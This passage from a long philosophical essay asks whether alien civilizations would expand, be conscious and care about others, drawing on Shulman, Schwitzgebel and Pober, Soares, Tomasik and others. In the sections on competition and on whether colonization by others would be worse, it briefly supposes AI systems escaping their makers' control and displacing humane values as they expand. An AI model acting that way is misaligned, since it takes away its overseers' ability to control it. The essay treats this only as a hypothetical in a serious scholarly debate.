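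Even this handicap would eventually be decisive in an infinite universe, but the expansion of space carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the competition to colonize must end. Shulman also expected probes to compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct the errors, which would make mutation far rarer than in living things. That would remove much of the variation that Hanson's selection depends on.

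If Shulman is right, selection has little effect on final goals. Hanson and colleagues make a related point when they call individual motives "mostly irrelevant" to the selection of behaviour that encourages colonization. Locusts and patient Eudaimonians behave alike while competing for territory, so selection favours neither. But it should favour patience, because a civilization that insisted on happiness now would lose territory to one willing to wait billions of years. It should also favour stable goals. Both traits are compatible with almost anything a civilization might ultimately want.

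Concern about suffering can even become a reason to hurry. The agent who valued settling a galaxy at −2 stayed home, but if a rival would settle that galaxy in the same way, staying home also leads to −2. Claiming the galaxy and leaving it empty would be worth 0, so the agent does better by getting there first.

Caution would still put a civilization at a disadvantage if expansion itself required causing suffering. If the only probes that work are run by minds that can suffer, a civilization that refuses to build them would lose to those that don't care about the suffering or accept it to keep up. If several designs work, the cautious civilization could choose a harmless one, but nobody knows how many do.

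Shulman's plan also depends on someone giving the probes goals beyond spreading, and on those goals lasting until the race is over. Settlers might also have to keep using most of their resources for defence, and so never get to use them for happiness. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help defenders, and that a colony under threat could use its resources quickly instead of saving them. His reply shows that kind civilizations can compete, which refutes the claim that they must lose, but it doesn't show how many would plan this well.

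Competition within a civilization could also end early if one government or AI controlled every launch and copied its goals accurately into each probe, leaving no rival factions. Only selection between civilizations would remain, and it is weak partly because civilizations with locked-in values would compete for territory only once, whereas selection on Earth builds up large effects as animals compete and reproduce over many generations.

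### Reluctant and inconspicuous civilizations

All of this assumes that some civilizations want to expand. Milan Ćirković, in *Against the Empire* (2008), rejects that as a default. He thinks interstellar travel will never be cheap, and that the costs of European colonization on Earth seem to have outweighed its benefits. *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) compares colonizers to parasites, which can spread quickly at their hosts' expense or do them less harm. It argues, as Haqq-Misra and Baum do, that rapid colonization may not last, and adds that the distribution of stars and planets will favor some strategies over others.

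These are good reasons to expect many civilizations to stay home, but the stars would remain unclaimed only if something stopped every civilization from expanding. Olson adds that even if advanced aliens tend to be "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain", one carelessly designed AI could expand in their place.

Civilizations that do expand may behave differently from those in the grabby model. Philosophical critics of that model break "grabby" down into four properties. *Fast* civilizations always expand at close to the maximum possible speed, *undying* ones last for cosmic ages, *loud* ones visibly change the regions they hold, and *suppressive* ones prevent new civilizations from arising there. If each property independently had a 50% chance of being present, only one expanding civilization in sixteen would have all four. Selection clearly favours the fast and undying properties, since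 civilizations without these properties will control little space unless they are extremely numerous.

The case for loudness, meaning visible changes to the regions a civilization occupies, is weaker. Large structures around stars might supply energy for expansion, but building them takes time, and probes could carry nuclear fuel instead. The critics also argue that selection might favour coexistence. A civilization that keeps expanding will eventually reach space that others already occupy, and it could try to eliminate them or offer to share. Sharing can benefit both sides, but visible changes to a region could make it less useful to a partner, attract stronger rivals or seem hostile. Successful expanders might therefore be discreet and cooperative, and might even let new civilizations develop inside their territory to learn from them.

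The critics concede that their argument is as speculative as the view it opposes. It also fits some motives better than others. A civilization that expands out of curiosity, or to detect threats early, could leave most stars alone. One that wants to create as many happy people as possible would need the stars' energy, and using it would be hard to hide. Quiet civilizations might therefore occupy most of space while louder ones use most of the resources.

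### A series of contests

Maxime Riché, in *The Convergent Path to the Stars* (2025), thinks selection begins long before anyone leaves a planet. He describes seven contests, each of which may eliminate most competitors:

| Contestants | Likely winners, according to Riché |
|---|---|
| Forms of life | Life based on carbon and water |
| Planets | Worlds that stay habitable for billions of years |
| Species | Social land animals that can build on earlier generations' knowledge |
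| Regions | Populous areas with good resources and trade routes |
| Countries | Technologically advanced ones with a lot of economic freedom |
| Companies | Large makers of digital products |
| Individuals | Those with the most influence over the first superintelligent AIs |

Riché calls the final winners "shapers". He defines them as the smallest group whose characteristics would give 80 percent of the predictive power of the whole civilization's characteristics. He guesses that they number between ten and ten thousand people on Earth. He thinks they are likely to be highly intelligent, competitive, good at working with others and interested in influence. If similar contests take place on other planets, alien shapers should resemble human ones more than a random sample of possible minds would.

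Evolved cooperation and shared economic problems, such as getting people to contribute to public goods, should narrow the range further. Riché starts from the principle of mediocrity, so he would need strong evidence that humans are unusual before expecting their civilization to produce very different value from an alien one. There are several arguments against this similarity, which he says his post does not review.

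The conclusion depends heavily on how strong the contests are, which he doesn't estimate. He allows that a mild contest might eliminate only a quarter, a half or three quarters of the competitors. If all seven contests were independent and each eliminated a quarter, 13 percent of the original possibilities would remain. If each eliminated three quarters, 0.006 percent would remain, about two thousand times fewer.

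Even severe contests might do little to narrow down the winners' values. Carbon chemistry and a habitable planet help a species reach space but place few limits on what it wants once there. The later contests reward wealth, intelligence and influence, which people pursue for many reasons. Two equally able founders of AI companies could agree about engineering but disagree about whether animals matter, or whether it would be good to fill the galaxy with people. A small disagreement of that kind could make an enormous difference if a civilization spends billions of years acting on its goals.

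The list of likely winners also comes largely from Earth. Riché cites the success of Europe and North America as evidence about which regions and countries win, but each of these contests has happened only once on Earth. Anyone who models alien history on human history will naturally find that aliens resemble humans. The argument about chemistry is better because it relies on the abundance and properties of the elements, which are the same everywhere, but the contest over chemistry has the least to do with values.

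The last contest, for influence over the first advanced AI, could even make civilizations less alike. That influence matters only if the AI's makers manage to pass on their goals, and the AI might end up with others. If they succeed, a small group's values could be more eccentric than a large group's. Suppose individual opinions on some moral question have a standard deviation of σ. The average opinion of 10,000 people chosen at random has a standard deviation of 0.01σ, while the average for ten people has a standard deviation of about 0.32σ. Two civilizations with identical pools of candidates would therefore typically differ about thirty times as much if ten people made the decisions as if ten thousand did.

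## Whether aliens and their machines would be conscious

The value of an alien future depends partly on whether the aliens and the machines they build are conscious. A civilization could fill a galaxy with machines and still contain no happiness or suffering if nothing in it had experiences. There is a fairly good case that evolved aliens with advanced technology would be conscious, but it relies on a link between behaviour and experience that nobody can yet explain. The case for their machines is weaker, and this matters because machines may end up using most of the resources.

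### The Copernican argument

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue that aliens would probably be conscious, and they try to do so without relying on any particular theory of consciousness. Their argument concerns "behaviourally sophisticated" beings, which are capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation at about the human level. These terms describe only observable behaviour, just as biologists say that bacteria communicate without implying that bacteria feel anything.

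Schwitzgebel and Pober assume that such beings evolve at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. If humans were the only ones with experiences, we would be astonishingly lucky, as if Earth were at the exact centre of the universe. They therefore apply the principle of mediocrity to consciousness, and call the result the Copernican Principle of Consciousness.

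Schwitzgebel and Pober respond to the objection that everyone is special in some way, just as any exact sequence of five playing cards is as improbable as any other. They reply that a royal flush still needs an explanation, because it wins the game and takes few words to describe. They think consciousness is special in a similar way, since some philosophers regard it as the main source of meaning in life. Having ten fingers isn't, so their argument gives no reason to expect that aliens have ten fingers.

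The principle rules out only the assumption that humans were extremely lucky to be conscious. Moderate luck is unremarkable, like being dealt two pairs in poker, which happens about once in 21 hands. In their 2026 draft *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel suggest that humans would be strikingly lucky if only 2 percent of sophisticated species were conscious, but less so if 20 percent were. Someone could therefore accept the principle and still think that four in five sophisticated alien species are not conscious.

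Schwitzgebel and Pober appeal to simplicity to argue for a stronger conclusion, that we should assume a sophisticated alien is conscious unless we have a reason for doubt. If some sophisticated species are conscious and others aren't, there should be some important difference between them. We would have a reason for doubt if an alien couldn't learn flexibly, or turned out to be solid wood inside.

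### What the argument assumes

The argument may fail in the same way as the sleeper's inference about the urn. If only conscious beings can be observers, every observer will find itself conscious, even if 98 percent of sophisticated species are not.

Suppose someone thinks that either all sophisticated species are conscious or only 2 percent are, and gives the first possibility odds of 1 to 9. If humans are a random draw from all sophisticated species, the chance that they would be conscious is 1 if all are and 0.02 if 2 percent are. Learning that humans are conscious then multiplies the odds that all sophisticated species are conscious by 50. The odds become 50 to 9, a probability of about 85 percent. But if humans are a random draw from conscious species only, they would be conscious in either case, so the odds stay at 1 to 9.

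Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that anything that behaves like an observer can count as one. If a nonconscious alien recorded a supernova and sent us the date, we could use its observation. On this definition, humans would be a draw from all sophisticated species, conscious or not, as the argument requires.

A better defence is that a nonconscious human species could have evolved, built telescopes and perhaps written papers about consciousness, whereas nobody would be here to wonder about life if it had never begun on Earth. Someone who asks about the species, rather than about themselves as a subject, can treat its consciousness as luck. Philosophers disagree about which way of asking is right, so observer selection weakens the argument without defeating it.

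Another difficulty is choosing the comparison group. Humans are very unusual in being conscious when compared with all things that contain carbon, such as trees and coal. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that the principle of mediocrity applies only where we lack evidence, and that we already know coal isn't conscious. But someone who thinks consciousness comes from one particular brain mechanism would compare humans only with other species that have that mechanism, and wouldn't be surprised if those species were rare.

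In an earlier version of the paper, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024) admit that they can't avoid some broad assumptions, including that consciousness is associated with the mental abilities behind intelligent behaviour. Most scientific theories of consciousness include a similar assumption, but the argument does little to persuade anyone who doubts that the two are associated.

### Brains with a different chemistry

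Pober and Schwitzgebel argue in a draft paper that consciousness can arise in substantially different materials, so aliens would not need bodies made of the same materials as ours to be conscious. They call this substrate flexibility. Their argument has three premises: the universe contains at least a thousand sophisticated species, these species differ substantially in what they are made of, and some of the ones that differ are conscious.

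In one recent survey, astrobiologists' median estimate was more than one technological civilization per galaxy. The argument that these species would differ from one another draws on chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from twenty amino acids, but the same few elements allow about 10⁵⁴ possible sets, and a partial search found thousands that matched ours on certain useful properties. Silicon can form many more stable compounds in sulfuric acid, which forms the clouds of Venus, than it can in water. Life in sulfuric acid might use silicon alongside carbon, though a silicon backbone for its long molecules is almost certainly impossible.

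If a fifth of a thousand species are conscious, it would be odd if all 200 shared our amino acids. Pober and Schwitzgebel count even a difference in amino acids as substantial, which makes their conclusion plausible but modest. A brain built from unfamiliar proteins could still have cells that work much like neurons.

Several philosophers and scientists think biological detail matters more to consciousness than an older thought experiment suggests. In it, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. The person goes on talking and acting as before, and so presumably stays conscious. Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block object that no chip could do exactly the same job, and that probably only another neuron could. A neuron's timing depends on the length of its branches, its membrane has tens of thousands of channels that respond to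 different chemicals, and nitric oxide passes through the membrane to act on structures inside.

Pober and Schwitzgebel accept the objection but point out that it concerns humanlike consciousness, and aliens may have some other kind. Block is stricter. He thinks similarity to humans at the right level of detail is the only sufficient reason to attribute consciousness to anything else. On his view, we might never be justified in calling a very different alien conscious, even if it is.

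The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties consciousness to the intrinsic properties of living material, and Godfrey-Smith has suggested that metabolism matters. An alien animal with different proteins from ours would still be alive and have a metabolism, so these views give little reason to doubt that it is conscious. They give much more reason to doubt that alien machines would be conscious.

### Intelligence without experience

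Nate Soares, president of the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks most technological species may well have no experiences. He suspects that human consciousness is fairly contingent on our evolutionary history, and that it involves at least one mental shortcut that other species may never have taken.

Soares argues that powerful results don't require experience. He imagines a time machine that performs a random series of actions, checks whether a chosen outcome has occurred, and, if it hasn't, resets time and tries again. If the outcome were a universe full of paperclips, the machine would keep resetting until some series of actions happened to lead to factories, spacecraft and defences against anyone who interfered. Anyone who saw only the final run would think a brilliant planner was at work, but the machine doesn't plan, learn or think.

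Soares admits that nobody could build the time machine. Schwitzgebel and Pober discuss a similar case, Block's imaginary being that behaves exactly like an intelligent person without thinking, and argue that natural selection could never produce one. The obvious way for a creature to act for years as if it had a long-term memory is to have one. Evolved aliens with spacecraft would therefore have memories, plans and some model of themselves. The time machine has none of these, so it can't show that a mind with all of them could lack experience.

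Another of Soares's examples is a closer analogy. Suppose all humans silently told themselves "I sneezed" after sneezing, and that whether a creature did this mattered morally. Dogs sneeze for the same evolutionary reasons as humans, but this isn't evidence that they tell themselves anything, because those reasons don't explain why humans say the words. Similarly, aliens might pull back from a flame for the same reasons as humans but lack whatever further process makes the flame hurt.

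Soares thinks people find this hard to believe because they understand other minds through empathy, which makes them see feelings even in stick figures. Empathy works well among humans because their brains are alike, but aliens' brains may be very different. His argument is a good reason not to infer experience directly from behaviour, but it doesn't show that the further process is rare. Soares says he has fragments of a model of consciousness that support his view, but he didn't set them out when he gave his odds, so nobody can check them.

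He puts the odds at 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 (a probability of 25 to 33 percent) that many rather than few advanced alien species are sentient, a word he uses interchangeably with "conscious". He also allows about a 1 in 4 chance that his models contain huge mistakes, and gives no odds for that case. If "many" and "few" were equally likely in that case, the overall probability of "many" would be 31 to 38 percent.

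Soares may disagree with Schwitzgebel and Pober less than he seems to. If a fifth of alien species were conscious, Soares might call that few, but it would be enough to satisfy the Copernican principle. Their main disagreement is about simplicity, because Soares thinks the difference between conscious and nonconscious species could be important yet impossible to see from outside, whereas Schwitzgebel and Pober expect it to show up in what the species can do or how they are built.

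Octopuses offer a partial test of whether consciousness is an accident of the human line. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. If octopuses are conscious, then consciousness either evolved at least twice or goes back to that ancestor, and either would make it look less like an accident. The biologist Robyn Crook reported in 2021 that octopuses avoided a chamber where they had felt the effects of an acid injection, and came to prefer one where a local anaesthetic had relieved them. A reflex can't easily explain that, but Soares could reply that a learned preference is still only behaviour.

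### What theories of consciousness imply

An agreed theory of consciousness would let us determine whether an alien was conscious, at least if we could examine its brain. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) notes that without such a theory, we couldn't be sure even about an alien brain that shared most features of ours.

*AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) reviews the leading theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that memory, speech and planning can all use it. In higher-order theories, a state is conscious when the mind represents that state to itself. Integrated information theory equates consciousness with the degree to which the parts of a system affect one another as a unified whole.

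Alien engineers would probably have something like a workspace, since building a spacecraft means using the same information for memory, planning and speech. They would probably meet most higher-order conditions too. Under a demanding condition set by the psychologist Axel Cleeremans, creatures learn to be conscious by modelling themselves as one agent among others. A solitary species might not meet this condition, but technology seems to require teaching, and teachers need some idea of what their pupils know.

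Integrated information theory is harder to apply because it ties consciousness to a system's causal structure rather than its behaviour. As *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) points out, a system that behaved exactly like a conscious being might not be conscious on this theory if its causal structure were different. An evolved brain with many feedback loops would probably be conscious, although nobody can calculate the theory's measure for anything as large as a brain.

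| View | An individual alien's brain | A hive as a whole | An alien machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Probably conscious | Conscious if information spreads through the colony and guides many of its activities | Conscious if it has a workspace |
| Higher-order | Probably conscious | Conscious if the colony represents its own states | Conscious if it monitors its own states in the right way |
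| Integrated information | Probably conscious, given enough feedback | Conscious only if more integrated than its members' brains | Depends on its physical wiring |
| Biological views | Probably conscious | Unclear, because the colony has no single living body | Probably not conscious, unless it is alive |

Schwitzgebel warns that most of the evidence behind these theories comes from humans and other vertebrates. An octopus's nervous system extends through its whole body, and its parts often work independently, so it is unclear whether it has a single workspace. Some of the conditions may also be too easy to meet. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading advocate of workspace theory, argued with two colleagues in 2017 that a self-driving car could be conscious after a few straightforward changes. Anyone who rejects this as absurd must think consciousness requires more than a simple workspace, and so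 can't be sure that aliens would meet the additional requirements.

With a hive species, it is also unclear how many conscious beings to count. *The ant colony as a test for scientific theories of consciousness* (2019) shows that insect colonies meet many of the prerequisites for awareness that humans and individual honeybees meet. Prospect magazine describes the idea that a swarm of ants could fall for an optical illusion as a whole, responding to a triangle that isn't there without any single ant seeing it.

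Some philosophers, including Hilary Putnam, have held that a conscious being can't have other conscious beings as parts. Roelofs (2019), in *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, sees no conflict between conscious ants and a conscious colony. Standard versions of integrated information theory rule out consciousness in a part if the larger whole is more integrated. Depending on the view, a colony of 100,000 ants could contain 100,000 conscious beings, or one, or 100,001. In real ants, each brain is much more tightly connected than the colony, so integrated information theory favours attributing consciousness to the ants rather than the colony. An alien hive whose members linked their brains directly might be a single subject, in which case counting its bodies would greatly overstate the number of conscious beings.

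### Alien machines

Schwitzgebel and Pober don't assume that a sophisticated machine is conscious if it imitates conscious beings. They base this exception on mimicry in biology. In the standard example, the viceroy butterfly has wings like those of the poisonous monarch because predators avoid monarchs. The wing pattern is a sign of poison in a monarch, but the viceroy has it because of its effect on predators, so it is no evidence that the viceroy is poisonous, though the viceroy might be.

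A toy that greets a child with "hello" is a mimic in this sense, and so, they argue, is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It first learns by matching patterns in human text. If a friend writes that a poem made her cry, her words are evidence of a feeling. But when a language model writes the same sentence, its training on human writing already explains the words, so they are no longer good evidence. Later training can reward a model for correct answers or completed tasks, which makes it less of a pure mimic. The mimicry argument removes only one reason for thinking that a system is conscious, and doesn't prove that it isn't.

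The designers of an alien probe would want it to explore, take measurements, repair itself and cope with emergencies, and would probably have little reason to make it seem conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober therefore tentatively suggest that we treat newly encountered alien machines as non-mimics. Some could still be mimics, because aliens might first have trained their AI on their own writings, as humans have, or a probe might imitate the species it met to win its trust.

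A machine may have no experiences even if it doesn't imitate anyone. AlphaGo became a champion at the board game Go largely by playing against itself, and few people think it is conscious. The Copernican argument is also weaker for machines. If all evolved species with technology were conscious and none of their machines were, humans would be ordinary for an evolved species, so it would not be surprising luck that they are conscious.

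Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether computer chips could support consciousness. Pober assumes that a material can't unless there is a reason to think it can. Schwitzgebel replies that once we accept that unfamiliar materials could support consciousness, excluding chips would be arbitrary if they can support equally sophisticated behaviour.

Meeting an alien machine might not settle whether it is conscious. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a blank white cube from the Moon turns out to contain an alien agent, and engineers find a way for humans to interact with it. After enough time, people might treat the agent as a fellow conscious being, as some do with octopuses, but they still wouldn't know whether it was one. If it took a century to finish a thought, people might not even come to treat it as conscious.

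The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that most advanced alien civilizations are probably artificial. Humans went from the first radio signals to computers that beat chess champions in about a century, and she expects other species to merge with their machines, or be replaced by them, soon after learning to signal across space. Any civilization we detect is likely to be much older than ours, so it has probably already made this transition.

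Schneider adds that such machines may have no experiences. People need conscious attention to learn something new, but hardly any to drive a familiar route. A superintelligent machine that had mastered every task might not need consciousness at all. She also thinks nobody yet knows whether the materials used to build AI can support experience.

Her prediction that advanced civilizations will be artificial is reasonable, particularly for expansionist ones, since machines should survive long journeys better than animals. It is less clear that mastery would remove consciousness. A civilization crossing unexplored space, with rivals ahead, would keep running into new problems. It might also value consciousness enough to keep it. Shulman's Eudaimonians, for example, could claim galaxies with unfeeling probes and fill them with happy people later.

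Soares thinks AIs are less likely to be conscious than evolved aliens. He estimates a roughly 90 percent chance that if someone produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1 percent would be conscious. He means AIs that nobody deliberately designed to have experiences, so his estimate has little bearing on aliens who kept control of their technology and wanted conscious successors.

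### Consciousness without feeling

A being could be conscious without being sentient. It might see colours and follow arguments but never find anything pleasant or unpleasant. The philosopher David Chalmers calls such imaginary beings Vulcans.

Vulcans, conscious beings that feel neither pleasure nor pain, are probably rare among evolved aliens. Pleasure and pain plausibly help animals to find food and avoid injury, and natural selection would favour them for the same reason on other planets. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka link consciousness to open-ended learning and list feelings of good and bad among the seven attributes of consciousness. But engineers could build a conscious machine that felt neither pleasure nor pain, or one that felt pain but no pleasure.

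Researchers look for feelings in animals with tests that compare good and bad moods. Bateson and colleagues (2011) shook honeybees to simulate an attack and found that they became less willing to try a smell halfway between one they associated with sugar and one they associated with bitter quinine. Prospect describes a proposal to test the emotional state of whole ant colonies by training them with rewards and punishments. But a machine could behave the same way without feeling anything, so these tests work best on creatures we already have some reason to think are conscious.

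If pleasure and suffering are all that matter, a galaxy of Vulcans, who feel neither, is worth no more than an empty one. Other theories of welfare allow that knowledge, friendship or the satisfaction of desires could make a life go well without any pleasure. Soares thinks humans might, on reflection, even prefer a universe of nonconscious evolved creatures with interesting cultures to one with nobody in it. Only sentient beings can suffer, so a future that contains them could also be worse than an empty one. How much they suffered would depend partly on how kind the aliens were.

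Whether machines are sentient may matter most, because they could use most of the resources. Suppose evolved aliens use 10 percent of the resources and have a 90 percent chance of being sentient, while machines use the rest and have a 30 percent chance. The expected share of resources used by sentient beings is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 36 percent. Halving the evolved aliens' chance of sentience lowers that share to 31.5 percent, while halving the machines' chance lowers it to 22.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but any estimate in which machines use most of the resources will be similarly sensitive to the machines' chance of sentience.

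## Whether aliens would care about the welfare of others

Aliens who could suffer might still be indifferent to the suffering of others. The evolution of cooperation gives good reason to expect that they would care about partners and relatives. But a spacefaring society would also have power over strangers, other species and perhaps vast numbers of artificial minds, many of which could never help it in return. Humans care about such beings to some extent. How likely aliens are to do the same depends on how humans came to care, and there is little evidence about that.

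### Three conditions for wide concern

Nate Soares, who doubts that most technological species are conscious, suggests that humans came to care widely about others because three conditions held at once. Our ancestors' success depended on people outside their families. They weren't clever enough to calculate how much each act of help would benefit them. And natural selection has had too little time to narrow our concern again. Soares doesn't know how often all three occur together. He guesses that many aliens would be grudging trade partners who would kill us if we were weaker, and that a smaller share would be friendly.

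The second condition has independent support. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe altruism as an evolutionary shortcut. People in small tribes of close relatives often couldn't tell whether helping would spread their own genes, but it often did, so those who simply enjoyed helping had more children.

Suppose an animal meets 100 strangers and loses 1 unit of fitness for each one it helps. Forty of them will later return a benefit worth 3 units. Helping everyone gains the animal 120 − 100, or 20, and helping nobody gains it 0, so if it can't tell who will reciprocate, selection favours helping everyone. An animal that could always tell would help only the forty and gain 80. Judging 58 percent of strangers correctly is enough to do better than helping everyone, but if the returned benefit is worth 10 units, the animal has to judge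 about 86 percent correctly. Indiscriminate kindness is therefore most stable when helping takes little fitness and the returned benefit is large.

Researchers could test each condition. If dependence on non-relatives widens concern, animals that live among non-relatives should help strangers more readily than similar animals that live in families. The rats that freed members of a different strain after growing up with that strain fit this prediction. A solitary species that made an effort to help strangers would count against it. Shoaling fish live in groups but show no obvious concern for one another, which suggests that company alone isn't enough.

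In simulations that Delton and colleagues published in 2011, agents who were unsure whether they would meet a partner again evolved to help even when another meeting looked unlikely. This supports the idea that generosity can come from uncertainty. But if calculation makes people less generous, they should also give less when they have time to think. A 2012 study reported this effect, but a 2017 replication in 21 laboratories found almost no sign of it.

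Whether selection has had time to narrow human concern for others depends on when narrower concern became an advantage. In a simple model, a gene that narrowed concern and gave its carriers 1 percent more offspring would take about 900 generations, or 23,000 years, to spread from 1 percent of a population to 99 percent. Farming is only about 12,000 years old, so selection may not have had time to adapt us to living among large numbers of strangers. But our species is about 300,000 years old, about a dozen times as long as the gene would need to spread. If early humans were already clever enough for narrower concern to benefit them, it must have increased their offspring by much less than 1 percent, if at all.

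Caring widely about others may benefit those who do it. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares considers an argument for this, much like Robert Frank's, based on the fact that sociopaths haven't taken over the human population. If the argument is right, such concern can last indefinitely, and friendly aliens should be more common than Soares expects. He replies that kindness is only one way to earn trust. A species could instead rely on a record of honesty, on minds that others can easily read, or on merging with its allies. Soares was writing about AI, but his reply applies to any mind unlike ours.

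He adds that people may feel empathy because they happen to model others with the same brain machinery they use to model themselves, so imagining someone else's pain can easily trigger their own. An alien whose brain used separate machinery for each could know exactly how much a stranger was suffering and not be troubled by it.

Even humanlike empathy might not extend to artificial minds. Brian Tomasik, a writer who prioritizes reducing suffering, discusses "suffering subroutines" in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011). These are parts of a larger program that work enough like pain in a brain to count as suffering. People who see feelings in stick figures could easily miss them in a subroutine, which has no face or voice. Aliens who relied on similar cues could run trillions of these subroutines without noticing the suffering.

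### Human kindness and human harm

Tomasik thinks humans are probably more empathetic than the average civilization because they seem much more empathetic than the average animal on Earth. He attributes human empathy partly to parental feeling and partly to trade. He also warns that people naturally prefer the morals they grew up with, so we would tend to rate our own species highly whatever it was like.

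Comparing humans with other social species that raise slow-growing young, such as elephants, wolves and chimpanzees, would be a better guide to whether aliens would care about others than comparing humans with the average animal. Most animals are insects, worms and other small creatures, none of which could build a spacecraft. Tomasik acknowledges that some of the causes of human empathy may operate in any species that develops technology. In *Why is it nice to be nice?*, Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2017) call selflessness widespread among both humans and animals. Humans do more for distant strangers than other social species do, but this may partly be because only humans have the means to help them, such as sending money abroad.

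Humans also do far more harm. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, there are three to four farmed land animals and about thirteen farmed fish for every living human. They report that 93 percent of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. In a 2021 critique of their article, Anthony DiGiovanni also points to the genocides of the last two centuries and to the primatologist Richard Wrangham's finding that humans are unusual among primates in how much planned violence they commit.

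Brauner and Grosse-Holz essentially reply that most of this harm is a side effect. Slave owners wanted cheap labour and farmers want cheap meat, and few wanted anyone to suffer. That is true of farming and probably of most slavery, though less so of genocide. But it gives little reason to expect better of aliens, because indifference evolves more easily than malice and was enough to produce factory farms.

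The harm humans have caused also reflects their power. Lions might well farm antelope if they could fence them in. Humans may therefore be kinder by temperament than other animals and still cause more suffering than any of them. Aliens with starships would be powerful too, so the behaviour of a powerful species is more relevant to predicting theirs than the temperament of weak ones, and humans are the only known example.

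### Why human concern widened

Most people now accept that slavery is wrong and that foreigners have rights, which few societies accepted a thousand years ago. Brauner and Grosse-Holz find such examples convincing as anecdotes but see little hard evidence of a general trend toward wider moral concern. They note that the essayist Gwern Branwen has collected cases where moral concern seems to have narrowed, though they find only some of them persuasive. The causes of the trend are even less certain than the trend itself, but writers usually credit trade, argument, wealth and institutions.

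Trade gives people a reason to keep strangers alive and to consider what they want. It would probably arise on other planets too, since advanced technology requires specialists, though members of a hive might share goods without trading. But trade protects only those who have something to sell. A farmer can take whatever a pig has to offer without trading with it, and merchants bought and sold slaves for centuries.

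The philosopher Peter Singer gives argument a larger role. In *The Expanding Circle*, he reasons that people who must justify their conduct to their group have to appeal to something other than their own interest, and then find no good reason to consider only the group's interests. Any species with language and public debate could reason the same way. British abolition suggests that argument can change policy, since Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 after a long public campaign, while the trade was still profitable. But the historian Christopher Leslie Brown has argued that the campaign was far from inevitable, and later movements elsewhere drew on its example, so abolition provides few independent tests of how much argument matters.

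Wealth makes it easier to help others. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that someone who finds an injured stranger can now call an ambulance instead of carrying the stranger home and nursing them. Alien societies that develop technology should also become richer, at least for a while. But wealth has also increased the harm to animals, and meat consumption per person has risen worldwide for more than fifty years. DiGiovanni observes that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large rise in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong.

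Institutions are the least likely of the four to recur in the same form. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020) that the medieval Western Church weakened Europe's clans by banning marriage between cousins, which led people to rely on strangers and to treat them more impartially. Part of his evidence is that Italian provinces where cousin marriage was more common have fewer voluntary blood donors. If he is right, an accident of church law did much to produce impartial concern. DiGiovanni allows that economic forces common to many societies could have produced similar cultures anyway. The field experiments with the ultimatum game give that suggestion some support, since people offered more where they traded more in markets.

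Of the four causes, trade and wealth seem the most likely to recur, but they do the least for the powerless. Argument could do more for them if the species already had some principle of fairness or sympathy to extend. I therefore expect many technological aliens to respect outsiders who could bargain with them, and far fewer to protect animals or artificial minds. If, as Buhler argues, expansion through space favours factions that worry less about suffering, even those few might later lose influence.

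### Whether colonization by others would be worse

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that if humans died out and someone else settled our part of the universe, the result would probably be worse. They admit that we can only guess whether aliens would be more or less compassionate than humans. They reason that what we would want after long reflection may depend on human culture or human brain structure, so our descendants are more likely to want it than aliens are. Either group would have powerful tools for getting what it wanted, so they conclude that we should prefer our descendants to be the ones who settle it.

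They think this should matter most to pessimists. In their example, Ana believes that human colonization would do more harm than good. If aliens would do even more harm, she has a reason to want humans to survive after all.

DiGiovanni disputes that less overlap with our values implies more harm, considering the question from the standpoint of people who prioritize preventing suffering. Aliens with goals unrelated to ours would create less of what we value, but might also create less of what we hate. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's mathematical model allows for this too. DiGiovanni doesn't think the difference would be large, because suffering is simple to produce and could be a by-product of almost any goal.

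He also doubts that humans are especially compassionate. If impartial concern comes from evolved cooperation and careful thought, aliens could plausibly care about suffering as much as we do. If it comes from particular cultures, as Henrich's work suggests, humans may have been lucky and aliens may care less. DiGiovanni concludes that neither side has a robust argument, since everyone is reasoning from one species.

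He is right that the evidence doesn't establish the size of the gap, or even its direction for someone concerned mainly with suffering. For someone who also values happiness, friendship or knowledge, Brauner and Grosse-Holz have the better case, because overlapping values make a civilization more likely to create those things on purpose.

Tomasik shows how a modest human advantage could disappear. Suppose expansion guided by human values would cause half as much suffering as expansion by aliens. Someone who wanted to minimize suffering should then prefer humans to expand only if aliens would otherwise come with a probability above 50 percent. But humane values might not stay in control of Earth's expansion. If there is an even chance that competition or a rogue AI will displace them, and the result is as bad as alien expansion, the expected harm from Earth rises to three quarters of the alien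 figure:

$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$$

The required probability that aliens would come rises to 75 percent. Tomasik thought it hard to be that confident, although he wrote before Hanson and colleagues published their model of expansionist civilizations. He also allowed that aliens might lose control of their own AI. If rogue AIs caused no suffering, the required probability would fall back to 50 percent.

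### Rescuing others

Humans might also relieve suffering they did not cause. The philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for voyages to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz count such opportunities in favour of human survival, especially for people who care most about suffering, because humans could not help if they were extinct.

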